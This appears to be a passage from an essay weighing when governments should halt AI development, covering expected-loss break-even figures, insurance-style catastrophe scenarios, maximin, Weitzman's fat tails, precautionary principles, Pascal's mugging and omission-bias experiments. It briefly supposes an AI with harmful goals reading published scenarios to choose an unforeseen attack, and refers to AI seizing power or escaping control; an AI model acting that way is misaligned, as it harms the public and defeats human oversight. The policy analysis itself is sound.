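In the example, officials might decide that any loss above 6 is unacceptable. A full halt would then exceed this limit only if it caused a collapse. If the collapse would come mainly from switching off hospitals, banks and food distribution, officials could exempt them. Suppose the exemptions cut the loss in a collapse from 12 to 5. They would also make the halt less likely to prevent a catastrophe, but its chance of doing so could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 before the loss from dangerous systems exceeded 6. Officials could test other plans in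 the same way, such as a limit on how fast developers may increase their systems' capabilities.

The method leaves officials to judge what counts as an acceptable loss and which futures the computer should generate. For the second judgement, water planners can draw on rainfall records and models of rivers. A computer model of AI development would contain mostly its builders' assumptions, so a plan that succeeded in ten thousand runs might have been tested only against variations of a single opinion.

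### Who writes the scenarios

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to build the list of catastrophe scenarios. One team describes a catastrophe step by step. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. Multiplying the two gives an expected yearly loss. The team then writes the next scenario, and its expected loss is added to the total.

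Analysts who look only at past events miss most of the risks that have not yet happened. If the imagined scenarios have a total expected loss of $4 billion a year and an ordinary analyst would have allowed for a quarter of it, that analyst's estimate would be $3 billion too low. Keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters who assign probabilities should also prevent panic, because the underwriters can give a lurid story a tiny probability. But Carpenter and colleagues show that if the underwriters share the writers' fears, the process may lead to an unjustified ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided.

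The US Treasury has run a similar exercise for terrorism since 2016, describing a hypothetical attack each year and asking insurers to estimate their losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. The paper proposes that the Treasury run such an exercise for AI. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year and has reached more than 700 insurers, according to estimates for 2017.

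The comparison supports only half of the proposal, because the Treasury mainly asks what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Insurers know what buildings and medical treatment cost, whoever causes the damage. They have no comparable record of how often an AI system would try to seize power. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the estimates can't be checked against reality without an actual catastrophe. A commenter on the 2026 article objected that insurers have already refused to cover AI risks because they cannot quantify them. The article's answer is that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, although that market grew with a government promise to pay most of the extreme losses.

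The exercise would therefore work best for disasters that leave insurers in business, such as the attacks and infrastructure failures warned of in the Breakthrough Journal. For permanent loss of control, it would mainly produce better scenarios. These would still be worth a few million dollars, because a detailed scenario shows where someone could have intervened. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, because an AI system with harmful goals might read the published ones and choose a method that nobody had imagined.

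### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers when governments should use maximin. He thinks it is usually a terrible rule for regulation, because the losses from avoiding the worst case can far exceed the benefits. Suppose a halt caused a loss of 8.9 instead of 1. If the systems were dangerous, halting would lose 9.9 and continuing would lose 10. If they were safe, halting would lose 8.9 and continuing would lose nothing. Under maximin, officials would halt, accepting a certain loss of 8.9 to make the worst case 0.1 better.

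Sunstein accepts that maximin can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is terrible. He is more doubtful when preventing it would impose very high costs or sacrifice very large gains. New technologies may bring what he calls "miracles", huge benefits whose probability is also unknown.

By this test, the case for a halt is good in the first two columns of the table, where a halt loses 1 and removes most of a loss of 10. It is poor once a collapse is a serious possibility, because the halt then has a terrible worst case too. The table also omits miracles. If safe AI would cure most diseases, stopping it would lose far more than 1. Someone who uses maximin to support a halt therefore has to explain why the list of outcomes should include the catastrophe but not the lost cures. The same question arises for precaution as a legal principle.

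Most officials know something about the probabilities. They may be unable to say whether the chance of danger is 1 percent or 20 percent and still be sure that it is above one in a billion. Maximin ignores that knowledge, which is a good reason to prefer a rule that uses ranges of probabilities.

### Fat tails and the limits of cost-benefit analysis

The economist Martin Weitzman argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that very unlikely disasters can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Using climate change as his example, he put the chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries at roughly 5 percent, and of more than 20°C at roughly 1 percent, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", but his argument depends less on the exact numbers than on how slowly the probability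 falls as the disaster gets worse.

A probability distribution has a fat tail when the chance of an event falls more slowly than exponentially as the event becomes more extreme. Weitzman shows that limited evidence tends to produce such tails, because a few observations cannot rule out that the whole system is more sensitive than it seems. Suppose there is a series of increasingly severe possible disasters, each leaving a tenth as much consumption as the one before. If relative risk aversion is 2, as in one of Jones's cases, each disaster does about ten times as much harm to well-being as the one before. With a fat tail, the probability eventually falls by less than a factor of ten from one disaster to the next. From then on, each disaster adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total has no limit.

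This result became known as the Dismal Theorem. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) explains that under its conditions society's expected loss is indefinitely large and standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied. Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by limiting how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, which is very large and cannot be inferred from any market. For AI, this leads back to the dispute about L.

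Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters but finds that the theorem's conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. The expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and the measure of well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm from the worst disaster is finite, however large, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later wrote that he cared more about the basic ideas than the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

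Even if Weitzman's dismal theorem held for AI, it would not settle whether to halt, because a halt might also lead to disasters of unknown size, such as a war or a permanent loss of technology. If both choices have infinite expected losses, comparing them gives no answer. Nordhaus's criticism does not refute Weitzman's more modest point that an analyst who leaves out extreme scenarios to make the calculation manageable may leave out most of the expected loss. This applies to the dangers of halting as well as to those of AI.

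### Building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to cope with unexpected harm, through measures such as technical expertise in government, better cyber defences and early warning systems. They oppose keeping AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because society would then depend on a few points of failure.

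Resilience works well when the harm can be repaired. Suppose a programme costs 0.1 and cuts the loss from a repairable disaster, such as a long power grid failure, from 10 to 4. It is worthwhile if the chance of such a disaster is above 1.7 percent. Many people whose estimates of extinction risk differ a hundredfold would accept that the chance of a large cyberattack is that high. The programme would also help somewhat if AI proved harmless, since criminals attack power grids without using AI.

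Resilience does much less against a catastrophe that nobody can undo. No backup system helps after human extinction, and a society that has permanently lost control of AI cannot use its recovery plans. Resilience could still make a catastrophe less likely. If better security reduced the chance of one by a tenth, the loss from dangerous systems would be 9.1 instead of 10, compared with 2 after a full halt. Spreading AI more widely might make matters worse, because it would strengthen the unilateralist's curse.

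Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a catastrophe is too speculative to justify a halt, but that amounts to claiming either that it is very unlikely or that officials should ignore it. Their policies do well across different views about how likely repairable disasters are, but how well they do depends on whether a disaster would be repairable.

Resilience also reduces the damage a halt would do. If hospitals, banks and power companies can work without AI for a few months, C is lower, and a halt is less likely to end in collapse. Halving C in the example would reduce the break-even probability from 11 to 5.6 percent. Officials who cannot agree on p could therefore still agree to require fallbacks. People who fear AI would gain a halt that officials might be willing to order, and people who fear a needless halt would suffer less from one. The second group may still hesitate, because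 a nervous government will order halts more often if they are less damaging.

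## Should a small chance of catastrophe be treated as a certainty?

Officials who distrust every estimate of the danger could instead adopt a rule that assigns the burden of proof. The best known is the precautionary principle, which spread through international environmental agreements from the 1980s. Its supporters point to past failures such as asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

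### Weak and strong precaution

The weak precautionary principle is that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Under the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992, governments facing serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* of 1998 goes further by calling for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, without limiting them to cost-effective ones, and by placing the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

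The strong precautionary principle holds that a possible grave harm justifies preventive action, whatever the cost, until someone shows that the activity is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects to the strong versions. He treats the weak versions as truisms, but useful ones, since nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure there was a problem. He also reproduces a list by the law professor Richard Stewart, which the table applies to AI.

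| Stewart's version | What it requires | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Officials may order a halt without proof of danger |
| Margin of safety | Activity stays below the level where anyone has found or predicted harm | Training stops well short of worrying capabilities |
| Best available technology | Developers use the best safeguards unless they show there is no appreciable risk | Every large developer must use the strongest known containment |
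| Prohibitory | A ban applies unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Nobody may train a system before proving it safe |

California's "compelling evidence" test leaves the burden of proof with the state. The Sanders bill is closer to the prohibitory version, but its ban on training could end without proof that AI is safe.

How hard it is to prove a system safe depends on the standard of proof. Suppose officials start with a 50 percent probability of danger and use the monthly test described earlier, which catches 80 percent of dangerous systems. Three months without an alarm bring the probability below 1.1 percent, the break-even figure when L is 100 times C. Nine months bring it below one in a million. If dangerous systems recognise half the tests and behave well in them, meeting these standards takes 10 and 31 months, even if each month's result is independent. The probability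 never reaches zero, so a developer could never prove with certainty that a system is safe.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the director of the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". Ron Suskind describes the briefing in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour segment of the same title. Cheney's wording may not be exact, since *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, complains that the book contains too many re-created conversations.

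Suskind argues that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the war in Iraq, according to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006). After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the administration had warned about. But Cheney had said publicly that there was no doubt Iraq had them, so an overstated probability may have contributed to the war as much as a rule for acting on low probabilities did.

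In the running example, at a true probability of 1 percent, a full halt has the lower expected loss only if the catastrophe is at least 111 times as bad as the halt. Officials who treated 1 percent as 100 percent would halt if it were only 1.1 times as bad. Between those figures, the doctrine leads them to halt when they should not. Above 111 times, it does not change a simple choice between halting and continuing, because halting is right at both 1 and 100 percent. Cheney was talking about a nuclear weapon, and modest responses such as questioning the scientists would easily pass the ordinary expected-loss test too.

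The doctrine does more damage when officials must choose among threats. Suppose a government can deal with only one of two equally terrible threats, one with a 1 percent chance and the other with a 50 percent chance. Dealing with the likelier one prevents 50 times as much expected loss, but officials who treat both as certain have no reason to choose it. They will also halt too often. If they halt in response to 100 separate warnings, each with a 1 percent chance of being right, about 99 of the halts will be needless. If L is 20 times C, the halts together cost 100C and prevent an expected loss of 18C.

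Evidence also loses most of its use. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* criticizes the doctrine for this, saying it separates analysis from action and makes mere suspicion the standard. An intelligence service could work for months to find out whether a threat had a 2 or a 60 percent chance of being real, and the response would be the same.

A strict one percent rule could also require measures that nobody wants. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review of a later book by Sunstein, points out that the rule seems to call for closing America's borders, because a cargo ship might be carrying a nuclear weapon. Closing them could itself cause thousands of deaths by increasing global poverty.

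### A principle that rules out every option

Officials who applied the one percent doctrine consistently would have to apply it to their own precautions. If a halt had a 1 percent chance of starting a catastrophic war, they would have to treat the war as certain too, and would then expect a catastrophe whether they halted or not.

Sunstein makes the same objection to strong precaution in general. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids any option that might cause grave harm forbids them all. In his words, it leads "in no direction at all". He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

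Applied to AI, the strong principle forbids both continuing and halting. Developers may not continue, because they cannot prove that their systems will never escape human control. A government may not halt AI, because it cannot prove that enforcing the halt will not lead to war, or that patients will not die for lack of a drug AI would have found. Halting only training does not solve the problem, because existing systems would still be running and rivals elsewhere might take the lead.

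The Wingspread Statement partly addresses this problem by calling for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action, so the risks of a halt would also be considered. But it includes no method for choosing when every alternative might be disastrous, and the burden of proof cannot settle the choice if supporters of a halt must carry one too.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the criticism of the principle as a dilemma in which weak versions are true but trivial and strong versions contradict themselves. He rejects several popular responses, including ignoring any danger for which there is too little evidence. That response fails whenever the precaution's own dangers pass the same test. For instance, if a plausible scientific argument is enough to trigger the principle, both an AI takeover and a war over data centres may qualify.

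Another response is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that regulating is an action, so any harm a regulation causes is harm the government does. A government that ordered hospitals to switch off their AI systems could not say it had merely allowed the resulting deaths.

### Conditions for planning around the worst case

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version of the principle, in which officials should use maximin only under four conditions adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them: nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence; the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees; the other options have unacceptable outcomes; and the outcomes under discussion are realistic.

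The case for halting AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and many people distrust the probabilities. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the danger is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person with a good income may care little about what AI could add to life, but someone with an incurable disease may care most about a possible cure. A halt that might end in war also fails the condition that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable minimum.

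Steel thinks the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is cheap and sure to prevent a catastrophe, almost every decision rule recommends it, so the case gives little guidance on precautions that are expensive or might fail. A full halt in the running example has both problems. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) casts doubt on whether Gardiner has found the core of the idea, and offers several practices from navigation that match people's intuitions better and that nobody could rank from weak to strong.

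Steel's own solution is proportionality, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides into consistency and efficiency. Officials first specify a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Consistency requires that the same harm and standard of evidence don't also count against the precaution. Efficiency favours the consistent precaution that does the least damage.

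If the harm is human extinction and the standard is a scientifically plausible way for it to happen, a halt enforced by military threats could pass the consistency test, because the RAND study mentioned earlier found that even a nuclear war would not cause extinction. If the harm is instead the death of a billion people, the same halt fails. An agreed halt to training, with inspections but no threat of force, might pass on both definitions, and efficiency would favour it over a full halt if it prevented the harm. The weakness is that advocates can pick the definition of harm that gives the answer they want, so officials would need to settle the definition before they considered particular precautions.

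*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on risk-avoidance, meaning that people may give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. For example, an official could square the chance of avoiding the catastrophe before comparing options. At a 1 percent danger, 0.99 squared is about 0.98, so the catastrophe gets a weight of about 2 percent instead of 1. At a 50 percent danger, it gets 75 percent. With L at 100C, the break-even probability falls from 1.1 percent to about 0.56 percent. The official is more cautious than the expected-loss rule requires but, unlike the one percent doctrine, still treats a 1 percent danger differently from a 50 percent danger.

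Sunstein later proposed his own principle. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. It reasons that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. It also relies on the difference between ordinary risk and deep uncertainty. The first two reasons support calculating the expected loss properly and acting on it promptly, but they don't support halting below the break-even probability. Only deep uncertainty could justify going further, and City Journal reports that even then Sunstein wants officials to remember that their precautions might create something worse.

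### Why ruin might be different

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues defend a stronger rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper mainly about genetically modified crops. They argue that ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover, must not be averaged with other losses. Someone who repeatedly takes a small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually. A 1 percent annual risk becomes a 63 percent risk over a century, and a 0.1 percent annual risk reaches the same level in a thousand years.

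Averages can hide a high chance of ruin. Suppose each round of a gamble increases a player's wealth by 10 percent but has a 1 percent chance of destroying all of it. After 100 rounds, average wealth has risen about 5,000-fold, but 63 percent of players have nothing. After 500 rounds, the average is far higher still, but all the wealth belongs to fewer than 1 percent of players. Humanity is like a single player, so it cannot make up for its own extinction with the winnings of others.

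Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. They think small-scale nuclear power falls outside it because its accidents are local. By that test, the rule might support halting an AI system that could copy itself around the world, but not software that reads X-rays in one hospital.

The argument is strongest if AI brings a new risk every year indefinitely. If the danger comes from a single transition to superintelligence, a 1 percent risk stays at 1 percent. The total also stays small if the yearly risk shrinks quickly. A risk that starts at 1 percent and halves each year adds up to about 2 percent, however long it continues.

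A permanent halt also carries a risk of ruin. If pandemics and other dangers bring a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, humanity will almost certainly be extinct within 10,000 years unless it finds a way to reduce that chance, and safe AI might be one. The ruin argument therefore supports a temporary halt better than a permanent one, because the aim is to lower the total risk over time. But comparing the risk of ruin from halting with the risk from continuing requires weighing probabilities, which the one percent doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary. And if officials refuse to accept any increase in the risk of ruin, whatever the benefit, they will have to base their decisions on even a one-in-a-trillion chance.

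### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem of tiny probabilities "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal assigns to the promise, the mugger can offer a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

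Claims about catastrophe can work the same way if the size of the claimed loss grows faster than its probability shrinks.

| Claimed loss if AI continues | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000C | 1% | 10C |
| 1 million C | 0.01% | 100C |
| 1 trillion C | One in a billion | 1,000C |

The least believable claim contributes most to the total. An opponent of halting can do the same thing by claiming that a halt has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 2 trillion C. Officials would then be comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, and ordinary evidence about AI would hardly affect the result.

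One proposal is to cap utility, so that no loss counts for more than some maximum. If officials cap L at 10,000C, the break-even probability can never fall below about 0.011 percent, and claims of larger losses have no further effect. But officials would then ignore differences between losses above the cap. If the cap were the loss of a billion lives, they would prefer a 1 percent chance of losing all 8 billion people to a 2 percent chance of losing 1 billion, although the first means 80 million expected deaths and the second 20 million. A cap that tightens gradually as losses grow makes such choices less extreme but does not avoid them.

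The other proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested one in 10,000, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such men ignored it. But one can divide almost any risk into pieces small enough to ignore. A 1 percent yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is about one in 36,500 per day, so an official who decided each morning whether to halt, using that threshold, would never act on it. Likewise, if 100 companies each added a risk of one in 20,000, regulators who assessed each one separately would ignore them all, although the total is about 0.5 percent. Assessing a policy over its whole duration reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide where one policy ends and another begins.

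Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) why any solution is likely to be hard to accept. In their example, a person who is sure to receive a benefit is offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the chance of receiving a benefit by 0.999 but makes the benefit vastly larger, so every trade seems worth making. After 10,000 trades, the person has exchanged a sure thing for a 0.0045 percent chance of something enormous. To avoid this, the person must either refuse one of the trades, however much larger its benefit, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. People who find both options worse than the gamble must accept that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a sure thing.

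### Which arguments for halting AI are exposed?

These objections do not apply to all arguments for halting AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. This argument does not resemble Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named. Someone who shares their view could still want a halt even if they capped the value of the future or ignored every probability below 10 percent.

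The table shows how much worse a catastrophe must be than a halt for halting to have the lower expected loss. It again assumes that a halt works 90 percent of the time and causes no new catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| 95%, close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view | 1.2C |
| 50%, Irving's estimate | 2.2C |
| 10%, the median AI researcher in the 2024 survey | 11C |
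| 0.4%, the median superforecaster in 2022 | 278C |
| 0.12%, the median sceptic in the 2023 discussion | 926C |
| One in a billion | 1.1 billion C |

If a halt cost people half their consumption for ten years, the loss from a catastrophe (L) would be about 25 times the cost of the halt (C) on Jones's measure for an average American, counting only people alive now. The arguments that start from a 95, 50 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe therefore don't need to count future generations or assume an unlimited loss. Someone who starts from 0.4 percent would have to assume a halt that cost less than a tenth as much, or count people not yet born.

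Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is 12 times Buffon's threshold of 0.01 percent, so a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities gives no reason to dismiss the risk. A cap on utility might give one if the case for halting depended on trillions of future lives. Irving's argument that decisive evidence will come too late can also be stretched to cover tiny probabilities. At 5 percent, the argument is an ordinary case for insurance, but at one in a million it would depend entirely on how large L is.

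Bostrom's 2013 claim about reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is the clearest example of an argument that depends entirely on a tiny probability. Anyone who uses it to defend a ruinous halt must answer the objections to Pascal's mugging, and so must anyone who opposes even a brief pause because of a tiny chance that it becomes permanent and deprives humanity of its whole future. wolajacy, who considers a permanent stop likely, avoids this problem in arguing against a pause.

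Arguments that start from a high probability of danger have a different weakness, because they can justify very dangerous ways of enforcing a halt. With L at 25C and the probability of danger at 95 percent, a halt has the lower expected loss even if it has an 81 percent chance of causing an equally terrible catastrophe. If the probability of danger is 10 percent, the halt's own chance of causing such a catastrophe must be below 5 percent. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Whether that is reasonable depends heavily on whether he is right to be nearly certain of catastrophe. A government that acted on 95 percent when the evidence supported only 10 would make the same mistake as one that followed the one percent doctrine.

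## Why do decision-makers halt too late or too soon?

An official may accept a break-even probability of 1.1 percent and still do nothing when the estimated danger reaches 5 percent. Ordering a halt requires a decision that everyone can trace to the official, while letting AI continue requires no decision. One source of such delay is what psychologists call omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Other pressures have the opposite effect. For example, an official who has just been blamed for an accident may halt too readily.

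### Refusing a vaccine that saves lives

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but can itself be fatal. They asked what death rate from the vaccine the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any rate up to 9 in 10,000 would save lives on balance. Only 9 percent would tolerate a rate of 9, while 57 percent gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23 percent would tolerate no vaccine deaths at all. Making the vaccine five times as expensive hardly changed the answers, so cost does not explain the reluctance.

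In a second experiment, students chose the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate an imagined child of their own. The table gives their average answers.

| What the students learned | Highest acceptable deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The vaccine has fatal side effects | 5.5 |
| The side effects kill only children in a risk group that no available test can identify | 4.4 |
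| The risk group consists of children with too much of a certain body chemical, which no available test can detect | 3.2 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails, so some children still die of the disease | 7.1 |

All that matters to a vaccinated child is the chance of dying, so a consistent parent would give the same answer in every case. Students became more reluctant to vaccinate when told that something about the vaccine was unknown, but a similar unknown about who was at risk from the disease had no consistent effect. Ritov and Baron suggest that people want to find out more before they act, even when nobody can. If officials react the same way, a report on the unknown side effects of a halt will make them hesitate, but an equally worrying report on the unknowns of continuing will not make them halt sooner.

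A student who accepts 5.5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from a disease gives a death caused by acting about 1.8 times the weight of one caused by not acting. With L at 100 times C, an official who weighed the harms of a halt the same way would raise the break-even probability from 1.1 to 2 percent, a small change compared with the experts' disagreements about p. But the size of the measured bias depends on how researchers ask the question. In another experiment, 40 students named the disease death rate at which they would start to vaccinate. Their average answer was about 11 times the vaccine's death rate when the vaccine killed 1,000 in 100,000, and 258 times when it killed 10. The first ratio would raise the break-even probability to 12 percent, and the second would rule out a halt at any probability. A few extreme answers can greatly raise averages like these. Ritov and Baron also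 say that most people in such studies show no bias, although the minority who do may be large enough to influence policy.

### Replications

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a classic 1991 experiment after publishing their plan. In one of its stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Critics had suspected that people judge action and inaction differently only when they see both versions side by side, so each of the 313 participants read just one. Those who read about a harmful action rated it more immoral than the others rated the inaction, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the person more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53.

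Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 results from 13 articles in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) and found that people judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If people's answers follow a bell curve, someone judging a harmful action is harsher than someone judging a harmful omission about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the bias. The evidence is less solid than the average suggests. Some tests indicated that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* also describes an earlier analysis of the same number of samples that gave 0.80, so the choice of statistical model matters a great deal.

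The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, so public blame may distort the timing of a halt more than an official's own reluctance to act.

### Bias or moral principle?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, deny that the vaccination studies show a general preference for inaction. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a simple choice with equal risks from the vaccine and the disease, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. People's choices followed the regret they expected to feel, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. *Messaging to Reduce Booster Hesitancy among the Fully Vaccinated* found a similar pattern for Covid-19. People who wanted a booster as soon as possible were much more likely than others to say they would feel greater regret if they skipped it and fell ill.

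Evidence from parents suggests omission bias, but critics dispute it. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Jamison and colleagues say the survey extends the laboratory findings to real decisions, but note the objection that its yes-or-no questions were too crude for this purpose.

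Even if people do prefer omissions, they may do so on moral principle. Ritov and Baron reply with a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing, so everyone would want the decision-maker to act. Ritov and Baron accept that actions usually deserve more blame than omissions, since people who act tend to know more and intend more, but they see no reason to keep the distinction when knowledge and intention are the same. They think an official who avoids acting to avoid regret is being selfish.

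The students' explanations suggest a better defence. When Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, the share who accepted the highest death rate rose from 9 to 47 percent. Many of them evidently objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. Officials once faced a similar objection to weakening hurricanes by seeding their clouds, because a weaker storm might hit different people.

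This objection applies only partly to halting AI. If the systems would otherwise cause human extinction, everyone harmed by the halt would have died anyway. If the systems are safe, the halt harms people who would otherwise have been fine, such as a patient whose drug arrives too late. Someone who holds the principle therefore has a reason to require a higher probability of danger before halting, but that reason weakens as the probability rises.

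### Which choice is the omission?

Halting AI would keep the world roughly as it is, while letting AI continue may change it enormously, so people who mainly wanted to avoid change would lean towards a halt. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the preference for the existing state from the preference for inaction by giving 50 people choices in which change would happen unless they prevented it. When people's answers depended on which option required action, 72 percent of the inconsistent choices favoured inaction. When their answers depended on which option was the existing state, 51 percent of the inconsistent choices favoured that state.

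The experiment suggests that, to an official watching AI systems that are already running, continuing will feel like doing nothing, however fast the systems are changing society. But it asked about matters such as library rules and bank accounts, with options designed to be about equally attractive, so it shows which way people lean when a choice is close, not that they would ignore a large danger.

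Laws can change what happens when officials do nothing. Under the Sanders bill, the ban on training would continue if a new department never finished its safety rules. Under a halt that expired after 90 days unless officials renewed it, the systems would restart if officials did nothing. A trigger agreed in advance can also make halting the default.

Fear of blame also pushes officials to halt too late. Suppose the public would blame an official for the full cost of a halt, but for only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe the official failed to prevent, because companies, legislators and other agencies would share the rest. If the loss from a catastrophe (L) is 100 times the cost of a halt (C), an official who cared only about blame would halt at a probability of 11 percent instead of the usual break-even of 1.1 percent. Such an official would never order a halt to prevent extinction,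 because nobody would be left to blame anyone.

### When officials act too soon

Drug regulators face the opposite incentive, because a drug stays off the market until they approve it. Patients harmed by an approved drug can name the agency that approved it, but patients who die while a useful drug is under review often never learn that it exists. Alexander Schmidt, head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, although hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Regulators can face pressure to move faster when the people harmed by delay know who they are. For example, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

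Whether this makes regulators too cautious depends on the disease. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, their limit was 24 to 28 percent, but for prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent.

Product liability works in a similar way. Ritov and Baron point out in their vaccination paper that American law held manufacturers liable for harm from the products they sold, but not for harm from failing to make one. In 1987 the only American manufacturer of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70 percent of the vaccine's price for lawsuits. About one dose in 310,000 caused permanent neurological injury, far less damage than whooping cough alone used to cause. A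 law that required approval for every new AI model would put officials in the position of drug regulators, and they would probably approve too few models. They might still hesitate to switch off a model that millions of people were already using.

A visible accident can also reverse the preference for inaction, because people then expect somebody to do something. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues showed this in 2002 with a story about two football coaches. Participants thought that a coach who kept the same team after a defeat and lost again would feel more regret than one who changed the team and lost. Ritov and Baron report that participants also prefer action to inaction when they see the decision-maker as responsible for the people affected. Jamison and colleagues likewise found slightly more regret for harmful inaction than for harmful action, the reverse of what they expected.

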